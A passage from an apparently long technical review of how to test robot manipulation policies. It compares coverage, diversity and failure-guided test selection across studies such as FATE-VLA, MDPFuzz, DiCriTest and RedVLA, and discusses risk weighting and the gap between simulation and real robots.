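| Random | position in space | 18,412 | 51.0% | 943 | 1 |
| Random | motor settings | 18,412 | 50.0% | 409 | 1 |
| Genetic | task coordinates | 18,412 | 11.7% | 16,477 | 7 |
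| Genetic | position in space | 18,412 | 21.3% | 12,526 | 2 |
| Genetic | motor settings | 18,412 | 9.3% | 14,408 | 2 |

A genetic search with 11.7% coverage found all seven patterns, while full coverage found three. The comparison favours the genetic search in several ways, so it is weaker evidence against coverage than it appears.

The largest problem is that the methods ran different numbers of tests. The genetic and random methods each ran 18,412 tests (four runs of 4,603), more than three times as many as the method with one test per cell. If the random suite in task coordinates were cut to 5,075 tests, it would contain about 3.9 patterns on average, hardly more than 3. A genetic suite of the same size would still contain about 6.0, so its advantage doesn't come from the number of tests alone.

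The coverage figures are averages for single runs, but the patterns come from all four runs combined. Together, the four genetic runs could have covered from 12% to 47% of the cells, depending on how much they overlapped. The four random runs in task coordinates could have covered up to about 95%, so random testing may have left far less than half of the space untested while finding its six patterns.

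The genetic search also had an advantage because Jiang and colleagues started it with information about risky regions from earlier exploratory tests, which do not count towards the 18,412. The result therefore shows that a search can find many failure patterns in a small part of the space when the researchers already know roughly where to look. It doesn't show how a search would perform without that knowledge.

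Some of the patterns are also very rare. The seventh is based on a single failure in the genetic search, and the random suite found the sixth only once. Two of the patterns may be the same event. In one, a recorded position of the tip lies inside the tissue, and in the other, the tip passes through the tissue between two recorded positions. Recording the position more often might merge them, and full coverage would then have found two patterns out of six.

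Even so, full coverage does not show that testing is complete. The suite with one test per cell missed four patterns that other tests found, although its cells were only about 0.8 degrees wide in each angle. The cells are defined by where the needle starts, so a suite can fill every cell and still miss patterns in where the needle goes afterwards.

Comparing the six suites of equal size, with 18,412 tests each, is fairer. The rank correlation between their coverage and the number of patterns they found is −0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero with only six suites. How the start was described mattered much more. The two suites that used task coordinates each found at least six patterns, while the other four each found at most two.

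The clearest case is the pair of random suites with 51.0% and 52.2% coverage. Sampling positions in space produced 943 failures, all with the most common pattern. Sampling task coordinates produced 609 failures with that pattern and 15 with five other patterns. If both methods were equally likely to produce the rarer patterns, a split of 15 to 0 would be extremely unlikely.

One possible reason is how the tests are spread over depths. The possible needle directions fan out from the entry port, so little of the reachable space is near it. If every direction is feasible to its full depth, the shallowest seventh of the depth range contains only 1/343 of the volume. Sampling uniformly in space would put about 54 of the 18,412 tests there, while sampling depth evenly would put about 2,630 there. The coverage percentage doesn't show this difference because thorough coverage of the deep cells can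 offset gaps in the shallow ones.

### A known defect and a second robot

Jiang and colleagues also tested an older version of the surgical robot's controller, which had a real defect that appears only when two motors are close to their limits. This is the closest the study comes to testing against a known list of faults. Random testing produced almost the same failure rate in the defective version (3.33%) as in the repaired one (3.39%). The genetic search produced failure rates of 91.3% in the defective version and 89.5% in the repaired one.

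The genetic search did better because it ran over 10,000 tests of each version near the motor limits, where the defect matters, while random testing ran fewer than 800 there. Random testing did show a higher failure rate for the defective version in this region, 6.1% against 4.2%, but with so few tests that gap could easily be chance. Neither method could identify which individual failures the defect had caused. A developer who suspects a particular region would probably learn more from extra tests there than from filling the remaining empty cells.

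Another experiment compared the two methods on the same task, using a Kinova arm with seven joints and almost equal numbers of tests. One test in each of 68,334 cells produced 11,296 failures. Random testing covered only 63.8% of the cells with 68,918 tests but produced 11,819 failures. This is unsurprising, because two suites spread evenly over the same space should have similar failure rates whatever their coverage. The experiment had one run per method and counted all failures together, so it doesn't show whether full coverage found kinds of failure that random testing missed.

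### Evidence from manipulation policies

For VLAs, the most direct evidence comes from Kanwal and colleagues, who compared six ways of choosing 200 pick-up scenes. The guided methods train a small model during testing to predict failure from the object and its position and orientation. The table compares random scenes with the guided method that produced the highest failure rate for each VLA. All figures are medians over ten runs.

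| VLA | Coverage, random | Coverage, guided | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 82.8% | 81.3% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | about 86% | about 86% | 35.6% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 82.8% | 83.1% | 54.0% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 66.8% | 70.1% | 95.3% | 97.5% |

For the first three policies, the failure rate rose by 20 to 30 percentage points with almost no change in coverage. Across all six methods, the rank correlation between coverage and failure rate is −0.26 for EO-1 and −0.19 for π0. It is 0.77 for OpenVLA, but that policy failed in at least 95% of scenes with every method, so the ranking of methods by failure rate depends on differences of one or two percentage points.

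These results show that a suite can find many more failures without covering more of the table. They can't show what a large increase in coverage would do, because none of the methods produced one. The guided methods could also find more failures by choosing a different object or turning it around, which wouldn't change the coverage score.

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLAMotor*, report a result that seems to support coverage. They started with random scenes from the generator that Wang and colleagues had built. From these, they chose scenes that were far from the VLA's training data, measured by the network's activations just before it selects an action, and removed scenes that were too similar to one another. They then compared their selection with the original random method, using 800 tests for each, divided between two VLAs and four tasks:

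| | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of object positions | 63.75% | 82.68% |
| Tests that failed | 669 of 800 | 723 of 800 |

Coverage and failures both rose while the number of tests stayed the same, and the increase in failures is too large to be due to chance. But Liao and colleagues deliberately picked unfamiliar scenes, in which VLAs are more likely to fail, so they would probably have found more failures even if coverage had stayed at 64%. The policies also failed in 84% of the random scenes, which left little room for the failure rate to rise. A fairer test would compare two sets of scenes that are equally unfamiliar to the policy, one spread over the table and the other concentrated in a few places.

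The coverage measures in both studies reflect only a small part of what can go wrong for a VLA. Jiang and colleagues point out that geometry alone can't capture changes in rendering, the wording of an instruction or earlier events in an interaction. They expect VLA tests to need coverage measures that also include these.

Neither VLA study began with a known list of failure modes, so neither can show what share of them a suite found. Researchers could try to create known failure modes by leaving certain situations out of the policy's training data, since they can't seed a fault in a neural network by editing a line of code. For the pick-up task, they might remove every demonstration with the sponge at the far left, and every one that combines dim light with a shifted camera. After confirming that the policy fails in those situations, they could build suites of equal size but different coverage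 and count how many of the known failure modes each suite finds.

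## Whether a more diverse suite finds more failures

A suite can cover the same cells as another and still contain more varied scenes. The argument that this variety should help has three steps:

1. Failures cluster. If a policy fails with the can in one position, it will probably also fail with the can a few millimetres away.
2. Successes therefore cluster too, so a scene that closely resembles one the policy has passed will probably be another pass.
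3. A scene far from all the passed ones is more likely to fail, so a tester should spread the scenes out.

The argument comes from ordinary software testing. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reviews 140 papers on methods that use it. The survey describes three patterns that failing inputs can form: a compact block, a narrow strip or isolated points. Earlier studies had found blocks and strips more often than points. Step 1 is true for a block, only partly true for a narrow strip and false for isolated points.

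### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing turns the argument into a procedure. The original version, from 2001, works as follows:

1. The tester runs one random test.
2. A program generates a fixed number of random candidates for the next test.
3. For each candidate, it finds the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. The tester runs the candidate for which this distance is largest, then returns to step 2 until a test fails.

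Suppose the can may stand anywhere along a 100 cm table edge and the policy has passed at 20 cm and 70 cm. The candidates for the next test are 30, 48 and 90 cm, which are 10, 22 and 20 cm from the nearest completed test. The next test is at 48 cm because that distance is the largest.

Spreading tests out can reduce the number needed to find a failure only up to a limit. If the policy fails in one of N equal regions, random tests take N attempts on average to hit it. Tests that never repeat a region take (N + 1)/2, so perfect spreading only about halves the number. Results that Huang and colleagues collect for twelve numerical programs fit this limit. Adaptive random testing improved on random testing by 34% to 52% for nine of the programs and by 1% to 11% for the other three. In another study, of eight library functions, the change ranged from −2% to 9%.

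Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that all the earlier evidence came from simulations or programs with unreasonably high failure rates. Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied that he would continue to disbelieve any conclusions about testing drawn from artificially injected faults, and that his own group had used only real faults.

Computing the distances also takes time. In a study that Huang and colleagues include, which covered eight object-oriented programs, the method was 21% to 94% more effective than random testing, but it was slower on six of the programs, in one case by a factor of 11. The added time matters little for robots. Choosing 200 scenes, each from ten candidates, takes about 200,000 distance calculations, which a computer finishes long before the first few rollouts end.

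### Small regions and many dimensions

Like testing one scene per cell, spreading the scenes out can't help much on a fixed budget if the failing region is very large or very small. With 200 scenes, random testing almost always hits a region that makes up 5% of the space. If the region makes up only 0.05%, no spacing can raise the chance of hitting it above 10% unless the tester knows where to look. Huang and colleagues list a low failure rate among the conditions that favour the method, but studies of it usually continue until a test fails rather than stopping at a fixed budget.

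Distances also become less informative as the number of variables grows. If scenes have two variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, the distance between two random scenes averages 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 25 variables, as in the scenes of Zhao and colleagues, the average is 2.03 and the standard deviation is still 0.24. The candidates are then all about equally far from the earlier tests, so choosing the farthest makes little difference.

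The method also tends to choose too many tests near the boundary of the space, and this bias gets worse with more variables. On a desk, it would place too many objects along the edges. Huang and colleagues describe several corrections, but none solves the problem of many dimensions.

### More failures or more kinds of failure

Even where failures do cluster, the argument doesn't predict a higher failure rate. Suppose a space has 100 equal regions and the policy always fails in ten of them. The table compares three ways to choose 100 scenes:

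| Choice of scenes | Expected failures | Failing regions found |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 6.3 |
| One in each region | 10 | 10 |
| All in one region known to fail | 100 | 1 |

Spreading the scenes evenly leaves the expected number of failures at ten, because it doesn't favour failing regions over passing ones, but fewer of those failures are repeats. If a study measures only the failure rate, diversity could therefore look useless even when it is working perfectly, and a search that keeps returning to one fault would look like the best method.

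### Geometric diversity and neuron coverage

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, counted distinct faults instead of failures. They studied image classifiers, which are much simpler to test than robot policies because each test is a single image. They tested six pairings of five networks with four data sets (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, and animals and vehicles), with accuracies between 83% and 88%.

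A classifier has no faulty line of code to count, so they defined a fault as a cluster of similar mistakes:

1. They collected the images that the network misclassified, from both the training set and the test set.
2. An image encoder, VGG-16, described each image with 512 numbers. They added the correct label and the network's wrong one.
3. They reduced these lists to fewer dimensions and grouped them with HDBSCAN, discarding the images that fitted no cluster.

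This produced between 85 and 187 faults per pairing. To check whether the clusters matched separate causes, they took the ten largest for each of two networks and retrained the network on 85% of the images in one cluster at a time. On average, the two networks then correctly classified 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that cluster, but only 28% and 30% of those in other clusters. The clusters therefore match separate causes fairly well, although some overlap.

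Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. For each size, they correlated the number of faults in a set with its geometric diversity, the determinant-based score, and with several other measures. Most of these were versions of neuron coverage, which carries the idea of code coverage over to neural networks:

neuron coverage = (neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold) / (all neurons)

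With six pairings and five sizes, there were 30 correlations for each measure:

| Measure | What it captures | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | volume spanned by the image features | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation | spread of the features around their average | 10 of 30 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | sections of each neuron's usual range that the tests reach | 5 of 30 |
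| Top-k neuron coverage | neurons that are among the three most active in their layer | 4 of 30 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | levels of how improbable the activations are | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | neurons activated above the threshold | 2 of 30 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | activations outside the range seen in training | 2 of 30 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | activations above the range seen in training | 2 of 30 |
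| Distance-based surprise coverage | levels of distance from the training activations | 0 of 30 |

Of the 210 correlations for the seven coverage measures, 18 were positive and significant, when chance alone would produce about five. Earlier studies reported better results for neuron coverage, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that those studies relied largely on adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network.

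Geometric diversity clearly performed best, but the relationship was weak. Four of the six pairings had correlations between 0.25 and 0.39, so differences in diversity accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the ranking. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage was significantly correlated with the share of images misclassified. Similarly, in the 100-region example, spreading the scenes out reveals more regions without producing more failures.

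VGG-16 supplied the features both for measuring diversity and for defining the faults, so a set that is spread out in those features may cover more fault clusters partly because both measures use the same features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether sets that covered more clusters of images in general also contained more faults. They found no positive link, which makes this explanation less likely. Using a separate encoder to define the faults would be a stronger test.

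The 20 correlations for these four pairings also vary surprisingly little. They are around 0.31, with a standard deviation of only 0.04. Since each was calculated from 60 sets, sampling error alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.12. An independent replication would therefore be especially useful.

Researchers still disagree about coverage of this kind. The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists five studies that correlate coverage with error detection and one that correlates it with input diversity. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a newer criterion based on how activations are distributed within each layer.

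### Distance and prediction in FATE-VLA

Kanwal and colleagues (2026) combined adaptive random testing with a learned failure predictor in a method called FATE-VLA. They also ran the farthest-candidate rule alone, so their results separate the effect of distance from that of prediction. They ran each method ten times on each VLA. Each run had 200 scenes, and each scene contained one of seven objects, such as a carrot, a spoon or a sponge.

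All the guided versions start with the farthest-candidate rule. Once they have seen at least one success and one failure, they train a small classifier on the scenes run so far and retrain it after every test. One version sorts the candidates from farthest to nearest and runs the first that the classifier expects to fail. Another gives each candidate a score:

score = α × (predicted chance of failure) + (1 − α) × (distance to the nearest earlier scene, rescaled to run from 0 to 1)

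The weight α is the current test's number divided by 200, capped at 0.85. Suppose one candidate has a 90% predicted chance of failure and a rescaled distance of 0.2, and another has a 40% chance and a distance of 0.9. At test 40, α is 0.2 and the second candidate scores higher, 0.80 to 0.34. At test 170, α is 0.85 and the first scores higher, 0.80 to 0.48.

Besides the failure rate and the coverage of object positions, Kanwal and colleagues report two measures of variety among the failures:

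- **Trajectory coverage under failure** is the share of trajectory bins that contain at least one failed run.
- **Failed object coverage** is the share of the seven objects with at least one failure.

The table compares random scenes, the farthest-candidate rule and the combined score:

| VLA | Method | Failure rate | Position coverage | Trajectory coverage under failure | Failed object coverage |
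|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | Random | 36.7% | 82.8% | 70.8% | 96.1% |
| | Distance | 38.0% | 81.5% | 70.3% | 98.6% |
| | Combined | 59.6% | 83.1% | 71.1% | 98.6% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | Random | 35.6% | about 86% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| | Distance | 36.5% | about 86% | 79.9% | 95.8% |
| | Combined | 62.8% | about 86% | 82.5% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA | Random | 95.3% | 66.8% | 63.2% | 100% |
| | Distance | 95.7% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 100% |
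| | Combined | 97.5% | 70.1% | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| π0 | Random | 54.0% | 82.8% | 72.1% | 95.7% |
| | Distance | 55.5% | 83.2% | 72.6% | 100% |
| | Combined | 73.7% | 83.1% | 72.7% | 100% |

Distance alone raised the failure rate by only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points, or at most three extra failures in 200 tests. The largest rise with a learned predictor was 29.7 points, for GR00T-N1.6 in the version that sorts candidates. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that diversity adds little to failure detection and prediction accounts for almost all of the gain.

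That is correct for the failure rate, but we shouldn't expect the farthest-candidate rule to raise it. In FATE-VLA the rule measures the distance to every scene already run, so it also keeps away from earlier failures. This is sensible for finding new kinds of failure but counterproductive for finding more failures. Any benefit should therefore appear in the measures of variety, and these mostly improved. Trajectory coverage under failure rose for three of the four VLAs, and failed object coverage rose for all three that were below 100%.

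These gains are tiny, however. Seven objects in each of ten runs make 70 cases, and 95.7% is 67 of them, so the improvement for π0 is three more cases in which an object failed at least once. The measure also can't show much difference, because each object appears in about 28 of the 200 scenes. Even if the policy fails on an object only 10% of the time, about 95% of runs will include at least one failure on that object.

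Trajectory coverage under failure has the opposite problem, because it tends to rise with the number of failures. For GR00T-N1.6, the combined score produced about 126 failures per run, compared with 71 for random scenes. If each failure were equally likely to fall in any bin, that increase would have raised coverage from 78% to about 93%. It rose to only 82.5%, so the additional failures were probably more concentrated than the random ones. The measure also can't use the same regions as position coverage, because one guided version reached 81.6% of the bins with its failures but only 78.1% of the positions with all its scenes.

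The distance measure may partly explain why spreading out the scenes did so little. It combines the object, its position and its orientation, so its value depends on how the tester converts these into comparable numbers. The area in which objects can lie measures 0.45 by 0.40 metres. If a tester numbered the objects from 1 to 7 and measured positions in metres, two scenes with different objects would always be at least 1 apart, while opposite corners of the area would be only 0.6 apart. Spreading scenes out by this distance would mostly vary the object and do little to vary its position.

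### Novelty in MDPFuzz

Distances between starting scenes may be the wrong measure of diversity, so some tools look for novelty in what the policy does. MDPFuzz makes small changes to earlier scenes and keeps a new scene for further changes if the policy earned a lower reward in it or if the resulting sequence of states is unlike those seen before. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rebuilt the tool and tested it with and without the novelty rule on seven tasks.

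With 5,000 tests per run, the version without the rule found at least as many faults on every task. It found 175% more on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and 33% more on a driving task in the CARLA simulator. None of the 20 settings tried for two of the rule's parameters justified using it. Measuring novelty also more than doubled the total running time on every task except CARLA.

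In this study, "faults" means failing scenes, so the result again concerns how many failures a search finds. Mazouni and Gotlieb also plotted the failures in two dimensions. On four tasks, the two searches and random testing found similarly distributed failures. On CARLA and a navigation task with several agents, random testing found more widely spread failures, while the searches found failures concentrated in particular clusters. The plots compress up to 406 dimensions into two, so they are weak evidence.

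Neither version of MDPFuzz beat random testing on one task, landing a simulated spacecraft, even though the task seemed ideal for a search that builds on earlier results. Its scenes varied in only two numbers, the policy failed in about 0.5% of them, and a map of four million scenes showed that the failures were unevenly distributed. Clustered failures alone therefore don't guarantee that such a search will beat random testing.

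### Random scenes in DiCriTest

*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) searches for scenes that are both varied and critical. A scene is critical if the agent fails its task or runs out of attempts. The tool divides the space of scenes into cells. It makes small changes to earlier scenes as long as recent tests produce enough critical ones. When they produce too few, it moves to untested cells, often ones next to cells with many failures.

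The results below are for ACAS Xu, with 100,000 tests per method. The counts for random testing and MDPFuzz are calculated from the percentages that Chu and colleagues report.

| Method | Critical scenes | Cells containing them | Mean distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 358 | 303 | 7,045 |
| MDPFuzz | 799 | 98 | 7,007 |
| DiCriTest | 973 | 135 | 6,211 |

Random testing found the fewest critical scenes, but they covered more than twice as many cells as DiCriTest's. Chu and colleagues see this as a limitation of random search, which is reasonable if the aim is to collect critical scenes. A tester who treated each cell as a separate failure mode would instead rank random testing first. Neither reading is certain, because a single fault could span hundreds of neighbouring cells.

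On the navigation task, random testing covered 783 cells to DiCriTest's 645, although DiCriTest found more than twice as many critical scenes. But on a task with a two-legged walking robot, random testing had the lowest coverage, with 110 cells to DiCriTest's 151. DiCriTest led random testing there by 37% in both cells and critical scenes, so coverage probably adds no information beyond the number of critical scenes. Chu and colleagues didn't run random testing on the two CARLA agents.

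The same suites can also look more or less diverse depending on the measure. Chu and colleagues ran DiCriTest on ACAS Xu with six settings of how strongly it favours cells near known failures. Across the six, the number of critical scenes has a rank correlation of 0.54 with the number of cells filled and −0.89 with the scenes' mean distance. More failures therefore tended to go with more diversity when measured by cells, but with less when measured by distance. On one of the CARLA agents, DiCriTest's critical scenes filled 42 cells and MDPFuzz's filled 9, yet by Chu and colleagues' similarity score, the agent's movements were more alike in DiCriTest's scenes than in MDPFuzz's.

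DiCriTest's advantage in critical scenes may also be smaller than it seems. It found 22% more than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu, but Mazouni and Gotlieb had already found 175% more on that task by removing MDPFuzz's novelty rule. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different numbers of tests, but a simpler search that ignores diversity might well have found more critical scenes than DiCriTest.

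### Outcome, distance and system

These studies appear to disagree mostly because they count different things. In FATE-VLA, DiCriTest and the MDPFuzz replication, the methods that found the most failures used earlier results to search for more, and spreading scenes out added little or hindered the search. Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted clusters of mistakes, and found more of them in more diverse sets. Even a raw count depends on which failures qualify. Zhao and colleagues' uniform sampler did badly largely because they excluded scenes in which every rollout failed.

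The choice of distance explains some of the remaining differences. VGG-16 features reflect much of what an image classifier responds to, so images far apart in those features may well cause different mistakes. For a robot arm, the direction from which the gripper can reach the object may matter more than the object's position, and distances between positions or between images don't directly measure that direction.

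The system under test matters too, because it determines how rare failures are. On ACAS Xu, random testing found a critical scene in 0.36% of tests, so a tester could plausibly miss a failing region by spacing the tests poorly. GR00T-N1.6 failed in 36% of random scenes and OpenVLA in 95%. A tester who runs 200 random scenes on policies like these already has dozens of failures to examine, and the harder task is finding out how many different faults they represent.

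## Which failures matter

A developer with a list of failure modes has to decide which ones to fix first. The importance of a failure mode depends on how often its situation occurs in use, how much harm the failure does, and whether it happens on the real robot or only in the simulator. For example, one failure may occur in every tenth task and require only a second attempt, while another occurs once a year and injures somebody.

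Frequency and harm combine into a single figure, the risk:

risk = sum over failure modes of (exposure × failure rate × severity)

Exposure is how often the situation comes up, the failure rate is how often the policy fails in that situation, and severity is the harm per failure. A failure mode that exists only in the simulator adds no real-world harm.

### Two suites with five failure modes each

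Suppose a home robot fails the pick-up task half the time in each of the situations below. Severity is 1 for a failure that only requires a retry, 10 for breakage or a spill, and 100 for an injury.

| Suite | Failure mode | Exposure per 1,000 tasks | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | misses the apple in dim light | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| E | closes on air when the camera is shifted | 6 | 1 | 3 |
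| E | takes the wrong can from a crowded table | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | can't lift a full bottle | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| E | lets a wet sponge slip | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| F | misses the can at the far left | 40 | 1 | 20 |
| F | grasps a neighbouring object | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| F | drops a glass bottle | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| F | knocks over a full cup | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| F | hits a person's hand | 0.4 | 100 | 20 |

Suites E and F each expose five failure modes, but the total risk of these failures is 10 in suite E and 100 in suite F. Suite F's total is higher because its failures are more severe and the policy would encounter them more often, about 35 times per 1,000 tasks compared with 10 for suite E's.

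This calculation must use the failure rate within each situation. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, computes this rate by dividing the number of violations by how often the safety-critical situation arose. It also reports how many such situations each policy reached, because a policy can avoid spilling a cup by never picking it up.

Testers can weight coverage in the same way:

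weighted coverage = (total weight of the cells covered) / (total weight of all valid cells)

Suite A, which uses only normal light, the default camera and a clear table, covers 5.6% of the 288 cells. Suppose 90% of real tasks take place in normal light, 95% with the default camera and 60% at a clear table, independently of one another, and all objects and zones are equally common. Suite A's coverage weighted by exposure is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 51%. If failures at a crowded table do ten times as much harm as failures at a clear one, weighting by both exposure and severity lowers its coverage to 11%.

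### Sources of the weights

Software engineers call a list of situations with their frequencies an operational profile. Driving researchers can build one from large records. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) combines recordings of everyday driving, similar recordings of crashes and near-crashes, and national crash databases. The everyday recordings show how common a situation is, and the crash records show how severe the consequences can be.

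There seems to be no equivalent for robot arms in homes, so a tester would probably start with logs from robots already in use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), on systems of several language models, uses a method that gives a range for each frequency instead of a single value. If m of the M tasks in the log belong to a situation, its share of use lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

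where s is a small number that sets how cautious the range is. With s = 2, a situation that occurs in 4 of 200 logged tasks has a share between 2.0% and 3.0%. One that never occurs has a share between 0 and 1.0%. If a hand in the robot's way never appears in the log, the risk from that failure mode could therefore be anything from 0 to about 495, compared with the 20 in the table. A short log says very little about the rare situations that may do the most harm.

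Severity is harder to put on one scale, because that requires deciding how many broken cups equal an injured hand. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) avoids this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity on how often any type of scenario may cause events of that severity or worse. In the example, the robot hits a hand 0.2 times per 1,000 tasks. At 50 tasks a day, that is once every 100 days, which would break any reasonable limit on injuries, however well the robot handles cans.

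### Guessed weights

A wrong guess can reverse the ranking of two suites. If the camera has come loose and is shifted in 200 of 1,000 tasks instead of 6, suite E's risk rises from 10 to 107, which is slightly higher than suite F's. If an injury counts as 1,000 instead of 100, suite F's risk rises to 280, and the hand accounts for 71% of it.

The assumption that factors are independent is also a guess. If 5% of tasks take place in dim light and 2.5% with a shifted camera, multiplying gives 0.125% for both together. But if people mostly knock the camera in the evening, so that half of the tasks with a shifted camera are also in dim light, the true figure is 1.25%, ten times as high.

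A language model's overall accuracy can depend heavily on the mix of tasks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Its overall accuracy is about 87% if nine in ten questions resemble the first test, but about 59% if nine in ten resemble the second. The original evaluation, *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), found that the mix hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did about equally well on both tests. Guessing the task frequencies therefore has little effect on the overall estimate when a policy fails about equally often in all conditions. The large differences between lighting, camera and starting pose in LIBERO-Plus suggest that VLAs fail more often in some conditions than in others.

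Testers can guard against a wrong profile by choosing tests that do reasonably well under several plausible ones. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) gives an example in which planning for one wrong profile leaves the software much less reliable than it could have been, while planning for the whole range of profiles avoids the worst outcomes.

### Unsafe outcomes in RedVLA

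Most of the failures counted so far are task failures, which may be harmless. A robot can also do harm while completing its task. In *SafeStage* (2026), four policies violated a safety requirement in 70.8% of their successful rollouts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, count these outcomes separately from task failures. They add a hazardous object to ordinary LIBERO scenes while keeping the task possible, and check each rollout for one specified violation. They define three types of violation by how the events unfold:

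| Type | When a rollout counts as unsafe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State-level | as soon as one event occurs | the robot picks up a knife instead of a bowl |
| Cumulative-level | when an event recurs more than a set number of times | the robot keeps knocking a plate |
| Conditional-level | when one event follows another that makes it dangerous | the robot turns on a stove and puts a book on it |

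They also sort the violations by what is at risk: household objects, the robot itself, the surroundings (through fire, for example), or people and things near a misused dangerous item. A rollout counts once if the specified violation occurs, whether or not the robot finishes its task. Any other harm in the same rollout doesn't count.

Across six VLAs, the robot completed the task and committed the violation in 50.4% of rollouts. An oracle that checks only task completion would have passed all of these. In another 34.6%, the robot was unsafe while attempting the task but didn't finish it. The robot was unsafe without ever touching a relevant object in only 2.6% of rollouts, so a general breakdown of the policy explains few of the violations.

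These rates don't show how often a robot would face such hazards in a real kitchen, because Zhang and colleagues built the scenes to provoke violations. In one comparison, the violation rate was 0.5% in ordinary scenes and 93.2% in hazardous ones. The overall rate would be about 0.6% if hazardous scenes made up one task in 1,000, and about 9.8% if they made up one in ten.

Even a simple average involves a choice of weights. The 135 scenarios fall into ten groups of 3 to 35 scenarios, and the headline figures weight every group equally. This gives OpenVLA a violation rate of 64.9%, far below the 95.5% for π0.5. Weighting every scenario equally instead gives about 87% for OpenVLA and 96% for π0.5. Most of OpenVLA's apparent advantage comes from 14 conditional-level scenarios in four small groups. OpenVLA was also the weakest of the six models at ordinary tasks, so it may not have got far enough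 to do the second, dangerous step.

On real robot arms, π0 and π0.5 completed three ordinary tasks more than 90% of the time. With hazardous objects present, they behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials. Each task had only ten trials, but an effect this large is unlikely to be an artefact of the simulator.

RedVLA records whether a violation occurred and not how serious it was. For example, its rule for a wine bottle registers any collision. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measure the depth of a violation as well:

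depth = min(1, (measured value − safe limit) / (severe level − safe limit))

For contact force, the safe limit is 200 newtons, based on an industrial safety standard, and the severe level is 400. A contact of 201 newtons has a depth of 0.005 and one of 500 newtons has a depth of 1, whereas a yes/no rule would count them the same. Each rollout is scored by the depth of its worst violation, and the Violation Severity Index is the average score over all rollouts.

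The index can change which policy looks safest. On LIBERO, OpenVLA had the smallest share of unsafe successes among 18 policies (10.8%) but the third-worst severity index, partly because many of its unsafe rollouts were also task failures. The index also doesn't fully measure harm. Tilting a held object by 30 degrees has the same depth as a 400-newton contact, but Fan and colleagues say equal depths don't mean equal harm.

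### Simulated failures on real robots

Studies that compare simulators with real robots mostly test whether both rank policies in the same order, and the rankings often match. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) ran five policies on a low-cost arm and in a detailed simulation of it. The two rankings were identical, but the simulator overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The simulator in *DREAM* (2026) also ranked three policies correctly, but mostly underestimated their success rates, by 7 to 14 points.

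For a tester who is looking for failures, the direction of the error matters. An optimistic simulator misses real failures, and a pessimistic one adds failure modes that don't exist. The results of Ranawaka and colleagues show how far this can go. All figures are success rates:

| Task | Policy | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | π0 | 100% | 34% |
| Stack dishware | π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
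| Stack dishware | GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Store a marker | π0 | 48% | 4% |
| Store a marker | π0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Store a marker | GR00T N1.6 | 32% | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.9 for each task, but π0 failed in 66% of its simulated attempts to stack dishes and in none of its real ones. A tester who sorted those simulated failures into modes would have classified problems that never occurred on the real robot.

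Precision tasks seem especially hard to simulate. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 on general tasks, but only 0.74 once three precision tasks were included. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation. On the real robot, it could often recover by trying again.

Safety results follow a similar pattern. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies under four matched conditions, with 30 simulated and 30 real rollouts for each of the twelve combinations. Across these combinations, safe success rates in simulation and on the robot had a correlation of 0.88, but their levels differed. The paper concludes that simulation predicts "which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is". The severity and failure rate in a risk calculation both depend on those levels.

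The most direct way to check a failure found in simulation is to rebuild the scene physically. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched in simulation for slightly altered object shapes that make a policy fail, then 3D-printed a few of them. A policy for inserting a plug succeeded in 90% of real trials with the normal plug, but in only 22.5% and 55% with two altered ones, close to the simulated rates of 25% and 45%. Real grasping success also fell from 80% to 30% with an altered mustard bottle, and from 90% to 35% with an altered screwdriver. This is good evidence that these four failures are real. Goel and colleagues caution that others may not transfer, since their simulator only approximates contact and friction.

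### Forecasting failures from edited images

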